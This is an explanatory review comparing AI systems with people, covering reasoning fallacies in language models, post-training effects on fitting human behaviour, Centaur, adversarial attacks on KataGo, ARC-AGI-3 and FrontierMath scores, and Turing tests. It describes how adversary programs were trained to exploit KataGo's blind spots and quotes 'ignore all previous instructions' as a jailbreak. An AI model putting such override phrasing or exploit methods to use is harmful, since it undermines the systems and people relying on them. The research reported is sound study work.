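The researchers identified human fallacies with a psychological theory, the erotetic theory of reasoning. One of its standard examples is about cards:

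1. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
2. Sally has a king.

Suppose that either Mary has an ace and Sally has a king, or John has a queen and someone else has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. In an earlier experiment, 60% of people said it follows that Mary has an ace. It doesn't, because Sally could also have a king in the second situation. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) explains errors of this kind by saying that people treat the first premise as a question about which situation they are in, and the second as its answer. On this account, people forget about the second situation because the king matches the first.

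Richardson and colleagues wrote a program that generates problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy, and presented them as stories about alchemy and other subjects. They measured general ability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The share of a model's wrong answers that matched the predicted fallacies rose with its rating, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). This correlation is modest, since one ranking accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other. The researchers found similar trends with two other measures of ability, on smaller sets of models.

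Like people, the models were also sensitive to the order of the premises, which makes no logical difference. When Richardson and colleagues reversed the order, between 20% and 88% of a model's fallacies turned into correct answers. The change in fallacy rate was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models.

Both studies can be right, because Hagendorff and colleagues measured human-like errors as a share of all answers, while Richardson and colleagues measured them as a share of wrong answers. Suppose a weak model gets 60 of 100 problems wrong, and 18 of those errors are human-like. A stronger model gets 10 wrong, and 5 of those errors are human-like. Human-like errors fall from 18% to 5% of all answers but rise from 30% to 50% of wrong answers.

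I don't think this is the whole explanation. If we count only wrong answers in the 2023 study, the share that were intuitive still falls, from 84% for GPT-3-davinci-003 to 37% for ChatGPT-3.5 and zero for ChatGPT-4. And in the 2025 study, the models got 41% of the problems right on average, with no correlation between accuracy and rating. The choice of problems probably matters too. The bat problem and similar ones follow a few templates that a model can learn, while the program combined premises in many different ways.

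The share of all answers that were fallacies had no significant relationship with a model's rating, so the 2025 result is compatible with stronger models being no more human-like overall.

Another study, *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, found that most wrong answers did not come from human biases. Even GPT-3.5, the model with the most human-like errors, made them in only 21.7% of its responses. GPT-4 nevertheless had the highest human-likeness score, 73.3%, because the study also counted correct, logical answers as human-like. A model that always reasoned correctly would therefore get a perfect score, even on problems that most people get wrong.

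### Psych-201

Famous fallacies are only a small part of human behaviour, and researchers chose them because people find them hard. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used a much broader dataset, Psych-201, which contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments, including ones on gambling, memory, moral judgement, economic games and language.

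Each record is a transcript of everything one participant read and did in a session. In one experiment, participants press E if a compound word exists in English and R if it doesn't. One participant correctly presses R for "bunkpunk" and E for "bloodshed", but wrongly presses R for "seaplane". The model reads the transcript up to each response and assigns that response a probability. To fit well, it has to allow for mistakes like the one about "seaplane".

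The researchers measured fit by log-likelihood and compared base models with post-trained versions of the same models, from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. They report the difference as Cohen's d:

d = (base model's average log-likelihood − post-trained model's) / standard deviation

They calculated d for each experiment and averaged the results. A positive value means post-training made the fit worse. The average was 0.11 for instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning, and 0.07 for adapting models to process images as well as text. The base model fit better in almost every individual comparison.

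These effects are small. If log-likelihoods followed a bell curve, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly picked score from the post-trained model was worse than one from the base model 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The finding is convincing because it is consistent across model families, sizes and kinds of post-training.

The main test omitted the chat markup that post-trained models normally receive, but adding it made their fit even worse, so the prompt format doesn't explain the difference.

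Post-training does more than make models overconfident, although overconfidence may account for part of the drop in log-likelihood. As in the earlier example with three chess moves, overconfidence worsens a forecast's log-likelihood without changing which option it rates most likely, so on its own it would leave accuracy the same. Binz and colleagues found that accuracy also fell in experiments with a fixed set of choices, so post-training must have changed which option the models rated most likely in some cases.

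The fit got worse in every area of psychology, most of all in reasoning and the study of language. The bat problem may explain the result for reasoning. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 96%, the intuitive error 2%, and all other answers combined 2%. Its average log-likelihood on the human percentages from 2023 would be −2.44, compared with −0.88 for a perfect forecast of people's answers. Training a model to solve such problems will make it worse at predicting people unless it treats prediction as a separate task.

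### Newer base models and newer assistants

Base models in the Qwen family fitted people's behaviour in Psych-201 better with each generation, whereas larger models predict reading times less well. *AI Capability isn't Humanness*, an essay by Roundtable, which sells software for checking that users are human, predicts that AI systems will become less human-like as they grow. That may be true of how they work inside, but the Qwen results suggest the opposite about behaviour.

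The gap between base models and their instruction-tuned versions also grew:

| Generation | Loss of fit from instruction tuning (d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The wider gap shows that post-training now reduces the fit to people more than it used to. The newer assistants don't necessarily fit people less well than the older ones, because the base models were improving at the same time. The trend comes from a single family of models, and the study covers only open models. The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't release base versions, so only those companies can run the same comparison on the assistants most people use.

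The researchers also tried persona prompts. Before each transcript, they added an imaginary interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire results. This hardly changed the predictions (effects ranged from −0.02 to 0.02). Personal details didn't improve them even in experiments with children and adolescents, where age is known to matter.

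One reason may be that the transcript already contains the participant's earlier responses. If someone has taken nine risky gambles in a row, knowing their age does little to help predict the tenth choice. The result concerns predictions about specific individuals, and a persona prompt can still help a model pass as human, as it does in recent Turing tests.

### When people stop following the textbook

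Post-training does not always reduce the fit. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. In one game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round. In another, a seller who knows whether a product is good tries to persuade a buyer to purchase it, and the buyer can remember earlier lies.

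The measure was the correlation between a model's forecasts and people's decisions. The base model had the higher correlation in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22, excluding pairs in which either model gave unusable answers or neither predicted people reasonably well. The differences were often large. Among the biggest models, the base model's median advantage was 0.36 in bargaining and 0.43 in negotiation.

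Other decisions had the opposite result:

| Decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Post-trained models also won more of the comparisons in the first round of the longer games. In bargaining, they won 61 to 32 in the first round, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round onwards.

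Shapira and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what people do from what they approve of. Post-training with human feedback rewards answers that raters like, which tend to be fair and cooperative. People who have just met may behave that way too. But after a few rounds they bluff, bear grudges and take revenge, and a model trained to give approved answers will underestimate this behavior.

In theory, post-training of this kind changes the base model's probabilities by the same formula as KL-regularised search, with a reward for raters' approval in place of the value of a move and a constant β in place of λ. Suppose that people cooperate 30% of the time after a betrayal, and the base model correctly predicts this. If raters' approval makes the reward for cooperating 1 higher than the reward for defecting, and β is 0.5, the post-trained model will predict a 76% rate, which is much less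 accurate. Now suppose that people cooperate 80% of the time in the first round, but the base model predicts 50%. The same training raises its forecast to 88%, which is closer to the truth.

The results for lotteries seem to conflict with Psych-201, where post-training made the fit to risky choices worse. Different measures may explain this. If people accept one gamble 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, forecasts of 99% and 1% put the two gambles in the right order and can contribute to a high correlation. But their log-likelihood is very low, because they give a probability of 1% to choices that 40% of people make. Many Psych-201 transcripts also include a long series of earlier choices, which makes them more like the later rounds of a game than the first.

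### Centaur and its critics

Researchers can train a model to predict people rather than use it as is. Centaur, the version of Llama fine-tuned on choices from 160 psychology experiments, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. The training added only 0.15% to the model's parameter count and took about five days on a single processor.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) compared Centaur with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur better predicted the choices of participants held out of training in all but one of the experiments where they made this comparison. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older models, because psychologists usually fit them to each participant separately, but here each used one set of parameters for everyone.

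Predicting behaviour in experiments it was not trained on is a harder test for Centaur. When the researchers changed the story in a learning task from spaceships to magic carpets, Centaur's average log-likelihood was −0.51, compared with −0.63 for Llama and −0.61 for the specialised model. Centaur also did better than Llama when they added a third option to a two-option task, and on logic problems, which were not in its training data.

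The most serious criticism of Centaur concerns how it behaves when it makes all the choices itself. In the usual test, it sees a participant's real choices so far and predicts only the next one. Suppose a participant chooses the left-hand option 55 times and then the right-hand one 45 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right 98 times out of 99, but if it plays by itself, it will never switch.

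Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur play by itself in three tasks:

1. One of two options pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 trials the chances swap. In some runs Centaur never switched to the better option. Llama switched more reliably, although Centaur was better at predicting the next choice.
2. Participants choose between two options either once or six times. People explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not show this pattern.
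3. Participants sort cards by a hidden rule, which changes without warning. Centaur had not trained on this task, and it made far more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

The first result is weaker than it looks because the comparison data came from a simple mathematical model of learning, not from people. The second is harder to dismiss. The *Nature* paper also reported that Centaur, playing this task by itself, earned about as much as people did and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues instead looked at how often it chose the better option as the trials went on. A program can match people's total winnings without matching how their choices change over time, so both reports may be accurate. But to stand in for human participants, Centaur needs to match those changes too.

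Liu and Ding (2025) argue in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that Centaur exploits statistical patterns in the experiments without properly understanding its instructions. Live Science describes one of their tests, in which they changed the questions to include the instruction "Please choose option A". A person who understood this would choose A. Ding compares Centaur to an overprepared student who has learned tricks for guessing the answers.

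Centaur's success with new stories and new tasks makes it unlikely that it merely memorised its training data, but those tests can't rule out shortcuts. For example, people tend to repeat choices that have just been rewarded, whether the story is about spaceships or carpets. A model that had learned only this tendency would predict people's choices fairly well in both stories, but would fail when an instruction told people to do something else.

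Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition at all. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur proposes no mechanism by which people think, and the same method could fit almost any data that contains regularities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. This is close to Block's argument about the table of conversations. It seems to be a sound objection to the claim that Centaur works as people do, but a model with the wrong mechanism can still predict behaviour well.

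### What the training rewards

Centaur's fine-tuning is a kind of post-training, yet in the Psych-201 study it improved the model's fit to experiments outside its training data by d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10). This gain is about twice the size of the average loss from reasoning training. Post-training therefore does not have to make a model less human-like, and the harm comes from what ordinary post-training rewards.

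Training a model to predict text makes it fit human behaviour better, and training it to predict people's choices improves the fit further. Rewarding it for correct or approved answers worsens the fit on average, but can improve it where people themselves behave correctly or as others would approve. The second conditional is therefore only partly true of language models. Better base models fit people better and are usually more capable, but the post-training that makes a model a more useful assistant or a better reasoner tends to make it less like people.

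A model can sometimes fit human behavior better without being less capable. The *Nature* paper reports that Centaur did about as well as Llama on ordinary tests of ability, and better on some. But when most people get a problem wrong, the same answer cannot be both correct and typical. To give either answer when asked, a model would have to treat "solve this" and "predict what a person would say" as different requests.

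Current assistants don't seem to be good at predicting what people will do. When Shapira and colleagues explicitly asked models to predict a human's choices in bargaining and negotiation, the base models still predicted better than the assistants in 105 of 108 comparisons. Telling the models to play a selfish or an emotional person also made little difference.

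## Strong systems that fail where people succeed, from 2022

Assistants match people poorly on the bat problem because they avoid a common human mistake. A strong system can also differ from people by making mistakes that people would not. If high capability brought a human-like pattern of strengths and weaknesses, a system that could do what people find very hard could also do related tasks that people find easy. Go programs were a good place to look for exceptions because by 2022 they were far stronger than any person.

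### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it:

1. The adversary plays against a fixed copy of KataGo. It trains only on its own moves, so it learns to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
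2. When it searches, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It starts against an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, the researchers switch it to a later version or one that searches more.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers stopped this by preventing KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. They then trained another adversary, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, and it found a weakness in how KataGo evaluates the board.

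In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this adversary. With ten million simulations, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

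The adversary is not good at Go. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the best professionals. Elo ratings can't represent a circle like this. Under the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo would put it more than 600 points ahead of KataGo, making it much stronger than any human player.

People can use the strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. The same player also won after giving the bot the huge advantage of nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since beaten several more Go programs in the same way.

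Such rings are presumably rare in ordinary games, so a program could match professionals' moves very often and still have this weakness.

The comparison with people is a little unfair, because nobody can make a fixed copy of a Go professional and train a program against it. People may have weaknesses that only a search like this would find. But people don't share this weakness, since novices can easily learn to defend against the attack.

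### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the new KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them:

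- **More training on ring positions.** KataGo's developers continued this training and added new examples. An adversary still won 56% of its games against the version from May 2024, which was using 65,536 simulations per move.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers alternately trained KataGo and an adversary for nine rounds. The final KataGo usually beat the earlier adversaries. But a new one, trained with less than 5% as much computation as this KataGo, won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 simulations.
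- **A different kind of network.** The researchers trained a program of professional strength on a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently from KataGo's usual network. It had the same weakness.

One new adversary did not use rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. Most of the other attacks used rings that differed in size, shape or the stones inside them. People find these variations about equally easy to handle. A person who understands why one ring is in danger can apply the idea to others, while KataGo seems to have learned about particular kinds of ring.

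Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only plays itself rarely faces an opponent that plays differently, so it may never have to correct a flaw that both sides share. The defences made attacks harder, and much more training of this kind might work, but as of 2024 nobody had shown that it would.

### Puzzle games without instructions

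The Go weakness was a surprise, but some researchers deliberately look for tasks that people can do and AI systems can't. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 small puzzle games built for this. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players would have to work things out rather than rely on what they already know.

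A system's score on each level it completes is

(human actions / system's actions)²,

with a cap for systems that need fewer actions than people. The human figure is the median for people who completed the level. If people need 10 actions and a system needs 20, it scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and a level that the system doesn't complete scores zero.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize contrasts such scores with people's ability to solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved another. The results add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%.

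momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the contrast between 100% and less than 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get a striking result. The complaint is partly fair, since a typical person would not have solved every game. But the scoring rule can't explain the models' failure. ARC Prize stops a system that uses five times as many actions as people, so one that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would score 4%. A score of 0.50% means that the models failed nearly everything.

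Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and then Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports. In September, OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Why one model has two scores

ARC Prize also reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and the software condensed long conversations so Astra could keep using them. EconoTimes (2026), a news site, still reported the same two scores in October.

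The Standard score is better for comparing models with each other, because they all play under the same conditions, but it is not clearly better for comparing a model with people. The people ARC Prize tested had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The Standard harness gives a model notes but removes much of its memory of its earlier thinking.

A harness can also contain human solutions, and a high score is then weak evidence of the model's own ability. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game with a harness that researchers had written by hand, and 0% without it. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, distinguishes such harnesses from general settings that any customer can use. He considers these settings fair as long as testers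 report them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By this standard, both of Astra's scores are fair.

### Research mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that very few people can solve. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes hundreds of original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems, which Epoch AI describes as research-level mathematics. A model can run code before it submits an answer, often a whole number, which a program then checks. The model doesn't have to prove that the answer is right.

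GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In May 2026 a Google system that coordinates AI models on research problems reached 48%, according to AgentWiki's *FrontierMath*, a wiki page that relies on news reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 97.6% in September, or 40 of the 41 private problems.

These scores exaggerate the improvement because the test changed between them. In June, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another 7. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the old version. The Google system's 48% may therefore have been closer to the highest possible score than it looked.

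OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the old version. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, which is the opposite of what we would expect if access had given its models an unfair advantage.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a harder test, made up of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed and nobody had solved by August 2026. Models have to supply a proof that a computer can check, at a cost of at most $300 per problem. Astra solved two, and the four other models solved none. People hadn't solved these problems either, so the failures don't make the models unlike people.

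Several models have scores on both ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath. The FrontierMath scores for the last three come from an OpenAI table that Vellum, a software company, reproduced.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, official or Standard score | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19% (old version) |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 20% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 73.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 97.6% |

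The two abilities have broadly improved together, but Fable 5 is better than Opus 5 at the mathematics and worse at the games. It is hard to imagine a person solving most of these mathematics problems but making so little progress in the games.

### The dispute over "jagged" intelligence

Many writers call this "jagged intelligence". Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that this unevenness shows AI systems generalise differently from people. A person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks, but an AI system may solve one problem and fail at another that people consider almost identical.

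Mitchell gives an example from a study by researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are rather small. How many does he have? The answer is 190, because small kiwis still count. In 2025 the researchers reported that every model they tested did substantially worse when they added irrelevant details like the five small kiwis. Newer models may do better, but Mitchell supports her broader claim by quoting Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

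The *ARC-AGI-3* paper agrees that models differ from people but considers "jagged" imprecise. It argues that models reason well in subjects where they have enough knowledge and where their answers can be checked during training, and that human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in this way. The claim about human reasoning seems too strong. Chess masters in Chase and Simon's experiment lost most of their advantage when the pieces were arranged at random, although the experiment tested memory rather than reasoning.

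Another reply is that people look just as uneven when we measure them by what machines do well. Suppose a person scores 2 on one task and 50 on another, while a machine scores 100 and 25. The machine scores 50 times as high as the person on the first task and half as high on the second. If we use the machine as the standard instead, the person scores one-fiftieth as high on the first task and twice as high on the second, which is equally uneven.

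This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks unevenness is a defect only machines have. It doesn't support the second conditional, because on this argument, people and machines still have different strengths. It also doesn't address Mitchell's point about similar problems, because KataGo could learn to defend one ring and still lose another, which is a failure within a single skill.

ARC Prize's tests can't establish how common such failures are, because they are designed around them. A forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, quotes ARC Prize's aim of highlighting "the gap between what's easy for humans and hard for AI". If machines matched people on 95 of 100 tasks and researchers built a test from the other five, the machines would do badly on it. That result would prove that the gap exists but not that it is typical. The choice of tests can also favour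 the machines. Mitchell points out that companies usually announce results on the tests where their new model beats its competitors.

### When a gap closes

ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible for AI to nearly solved in about six months. A model's failure at a task people find manageable is therefore weak evidence that its successors will fail too. Weaknesses may last longer when someone keeps looking for new ones. The ring attack on KataGo kept working through at least 17 months of repairs, partly because each new adversary trained against the repaired program. The format of ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, stayed the same.

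A fixed format also makes it harder to tell how general an improvement is. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that Gemini 3 used the colour code of the earlier ARC tests without being told it, which suggests that it had trained on a lot of similar material. Opus 5 came out after ARC-AGI-3's format was public. ARC Prize credits its progress to better reasoning, but Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller on a private set of puzzle games called Witness. It did well on a game with common rules but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement, so deliberate training on similar puzzles is possible but unproven.

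Astra is still uneven too. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measured its hallucination rate at 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate reflects how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. A mathematician who could solve nearly all of Tier 4 would probably be better at recognising the limits of their knowledge.

A high score also doesn't show that Astra plays like a person. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It also kept notes in a compact algebraic code of its own. Astra is clearly very capable at these games, but it is more efficient than ordinary players and its method may also differ from theirs.

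A better test of likeness would be whether people and models find the same games hard. ARC Prize has published people's moves in the public games, so researchers could compare them with a model's. The results for Opus 4.6 hint at agreement. Only 2 of 14 people solved the game it failed even with the handwritten harness, while half of the people solved the game on which the harness helped. Two games are far too few to establish a pattern. With the Provider Adapter, Astra now fails too rarely for its errors to reveal a pattern, so researchers would have to compare where it explores first or which levels take it the most actions.

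## Language models in the Turing test, from 2023

By 2026, language models could solve mathematics problems that very few people can solve, but this ability doesn't show how well they pass for people in conversation. Researchers have tested that directly since 2023. In the most careful of these experiments, the same model could pass or fail depending on whether its instructions described a character to play.

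In many of the tests, an interrogator talked to a single partner, then said whether it was a person or a machine. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an online game in which over 1.5 million players had two-minute chats of this kind. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games against a bot.

Two-party results are hard to interpret. If an interrogator calls 80% of partners human regardless of what they say, a program will be judged human 80% of the time. In a three-party test, which is closer to Turing's original game, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine, knows that exactly one is human, and can compare them directly.

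### The three-party experiment

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. Each participant acted as interrogator in four games and as the human witness in another four.

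The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the interrogator it was human. They also described the game and recent news. In the persona prompt, they added an instruction to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They gave GPT-4o only the basic prompt. They also included ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could recognise a weak opponent.

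The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI system as the human in 1,023 games. Guessing would give 50%.

| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

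Interrogators in both groups chose GPT-4.5 with a persona over a real person significantly more than 50% of the time. The evidence that LLaMa passed is weaker, because its 45% among undergraduates comes from 108 games and is compatible with a true rate of about 36% to 55%. The undergraduates may therefore have been able to detect it slightly better than chance.

The test is also easier to pass with fewer games, because any score not significantly below 50% counts as a pass. GPT-4.5 without a persona passed on Prolific with a score of 42% because it played only 76 games there. ELIZA's low scores show that the interrogators were not simply guessing, which would also have produced scores near 50%.

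Jones and Bergen then ran 396 15-minute games with 205 new participants from Prolific. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

These results are best compared with the earlier Prolific column, where LLaMa scored 65% and ELIZA 27%. Both scores fell by about ten points in the longer games. Each fall is small enough to be due to chance. The extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but not enough to identify either language model reliably.

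### The same model with different instructions

Adding the persona raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73% and LLaMa's from 38% to 56%. The prompt did not change either model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds, so each model's underlying knowledge and reasoning ability stayed the same. This is strong evidence that a Turing test score does not simply measure capability.

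The choice of model still mattered. The two models scored about the same without a persona, but when both had one, GPT-4.5 scored 17 points higher than LLaMa. A plausible explanation is that the prompt described convincing behaviour to both models, and GPT-4.5 was better at producing it.

If so, the models without personas were told to seem human but did not work out how. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models can appear human-like but are less able to figure out what that would take. This could count as a missing capability, but it is a narrow one, and a short description of a character was enough to make up for it.

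Persona prompts hardly improved models' predictions of individual people in Psych-201. This is compatible with the Turing test result because a model taking the test only has to seem like a believable person. The interrogator has no way to check details the model invents, such as a job or a favourite band.

### Why ignorance looks human

Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In the five-minute games, only 12% of conversations included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, and some of those were about current events. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. In 19%, they asked whether the witness was human.

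Small talk is a poor test because models have trained on so much human conversation. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" meant to override the model's prompt. Few interrogators did either, and those who did may have been better judges whatever they typed.

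Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's writing style, but some of the most accurate verdicts relied on a witness's lack of knowledge. One interrogator judged a witness to be human because "They didn't know something that any AI should know." Turing could expect gaps in knowledge to expose a machine, because knowledge used to be hard for machines. Language models can now answer questions on almost any subject, so a witness who can't is more likely to be a person.

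The judges who mistook Cynthia Clay for a computer in 1991 reasoned in a similar way, but no program of the time knew Shakespeare as well as she did. The reasoning works better now because language models can have that much knowledge. It also means that a model can seem more human by hiding its ability, much as Turing's machine had to make mistakes in arithmetic.

### How a machine can seem more human than people

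In a Turing test, a machine can be judged human more often than real people are. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than many real people do.

Suppose interrogators judge only by writing style and expect people to write casually. If 60% of human witnesses write casually, a program that always does so will face a formal writer in 40% of games and win all of them. In the other 60%, the interrogator can only guess, so the program wins half. Overall, it wins 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, of its games.

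A perfect mimic would write casually only 60% of the time and score 50%. The more successful program is therefore the worse imitation, because it varies less than people do, like the chess program that always plays the move people play most often.

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. They did no better than chance at identifying the real human, which is what indistinguishability requires. But if they had learned the results and reversed their choices, they would have been right 73% of the time, which suggests that GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from the human witnesses. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ in this way too, since interrogators would choose some human witnesses more often than others. Their reply is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 can pass for a person, but not of the claim that it behaves like a typical one.

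The transcripts also contain evidence that interrogators missed. *HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) analysed 557 of the longer games from this research. The interrogators had been right in 55% of them, while GPT-5 was right in 65% when it read both conversations. The researchers then had GPT-5 rate each conversation on 32 traits, such as brevity and typing errors, and trained a simple statistical model to weigh the ratings. The statistical model correctly identified whether a witness was human 77% of the time.

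The comparison is a little unfair to the interrogators, because the statistical model learned from labelled examples while the interrogators received no feedback. Still, a system that one set of judges can't distinguish from a human can be fairly easy for another to detect.

### Objections to the result

One objection is that the interrogators were ordinary people. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently improved accuracy. This is some evidence that the result would hold for other judges, but even the moderately well-informed participants were not specialists. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues tested 33 AI experts on mostly older systems. The experts recognised AI-written answers better than other judges did, but were no better at recognising human ones. Jones and Bergen agree that a test with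 experts would be useful.

A second objection is that the games are too short. The 15-minute replication partly addresses this, but people sometimes talk online for hours or weeks, and over that time a model might contradict itself or run out of plausible details. Jones and Bergen suggest tests lasting an hour or more.

Whether judges can ask their own questions also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that people shown finished conversations averaged only 57% accuracy. Judges who questioned a person and GPT-3.5 live were right every time, perhaps partly because GPT-3.5 tended to reveal that it was an AI. When the researchers later used a LLaMA model with its safeguards disabled, judges made some mistakes, but they did better in longer conversations.

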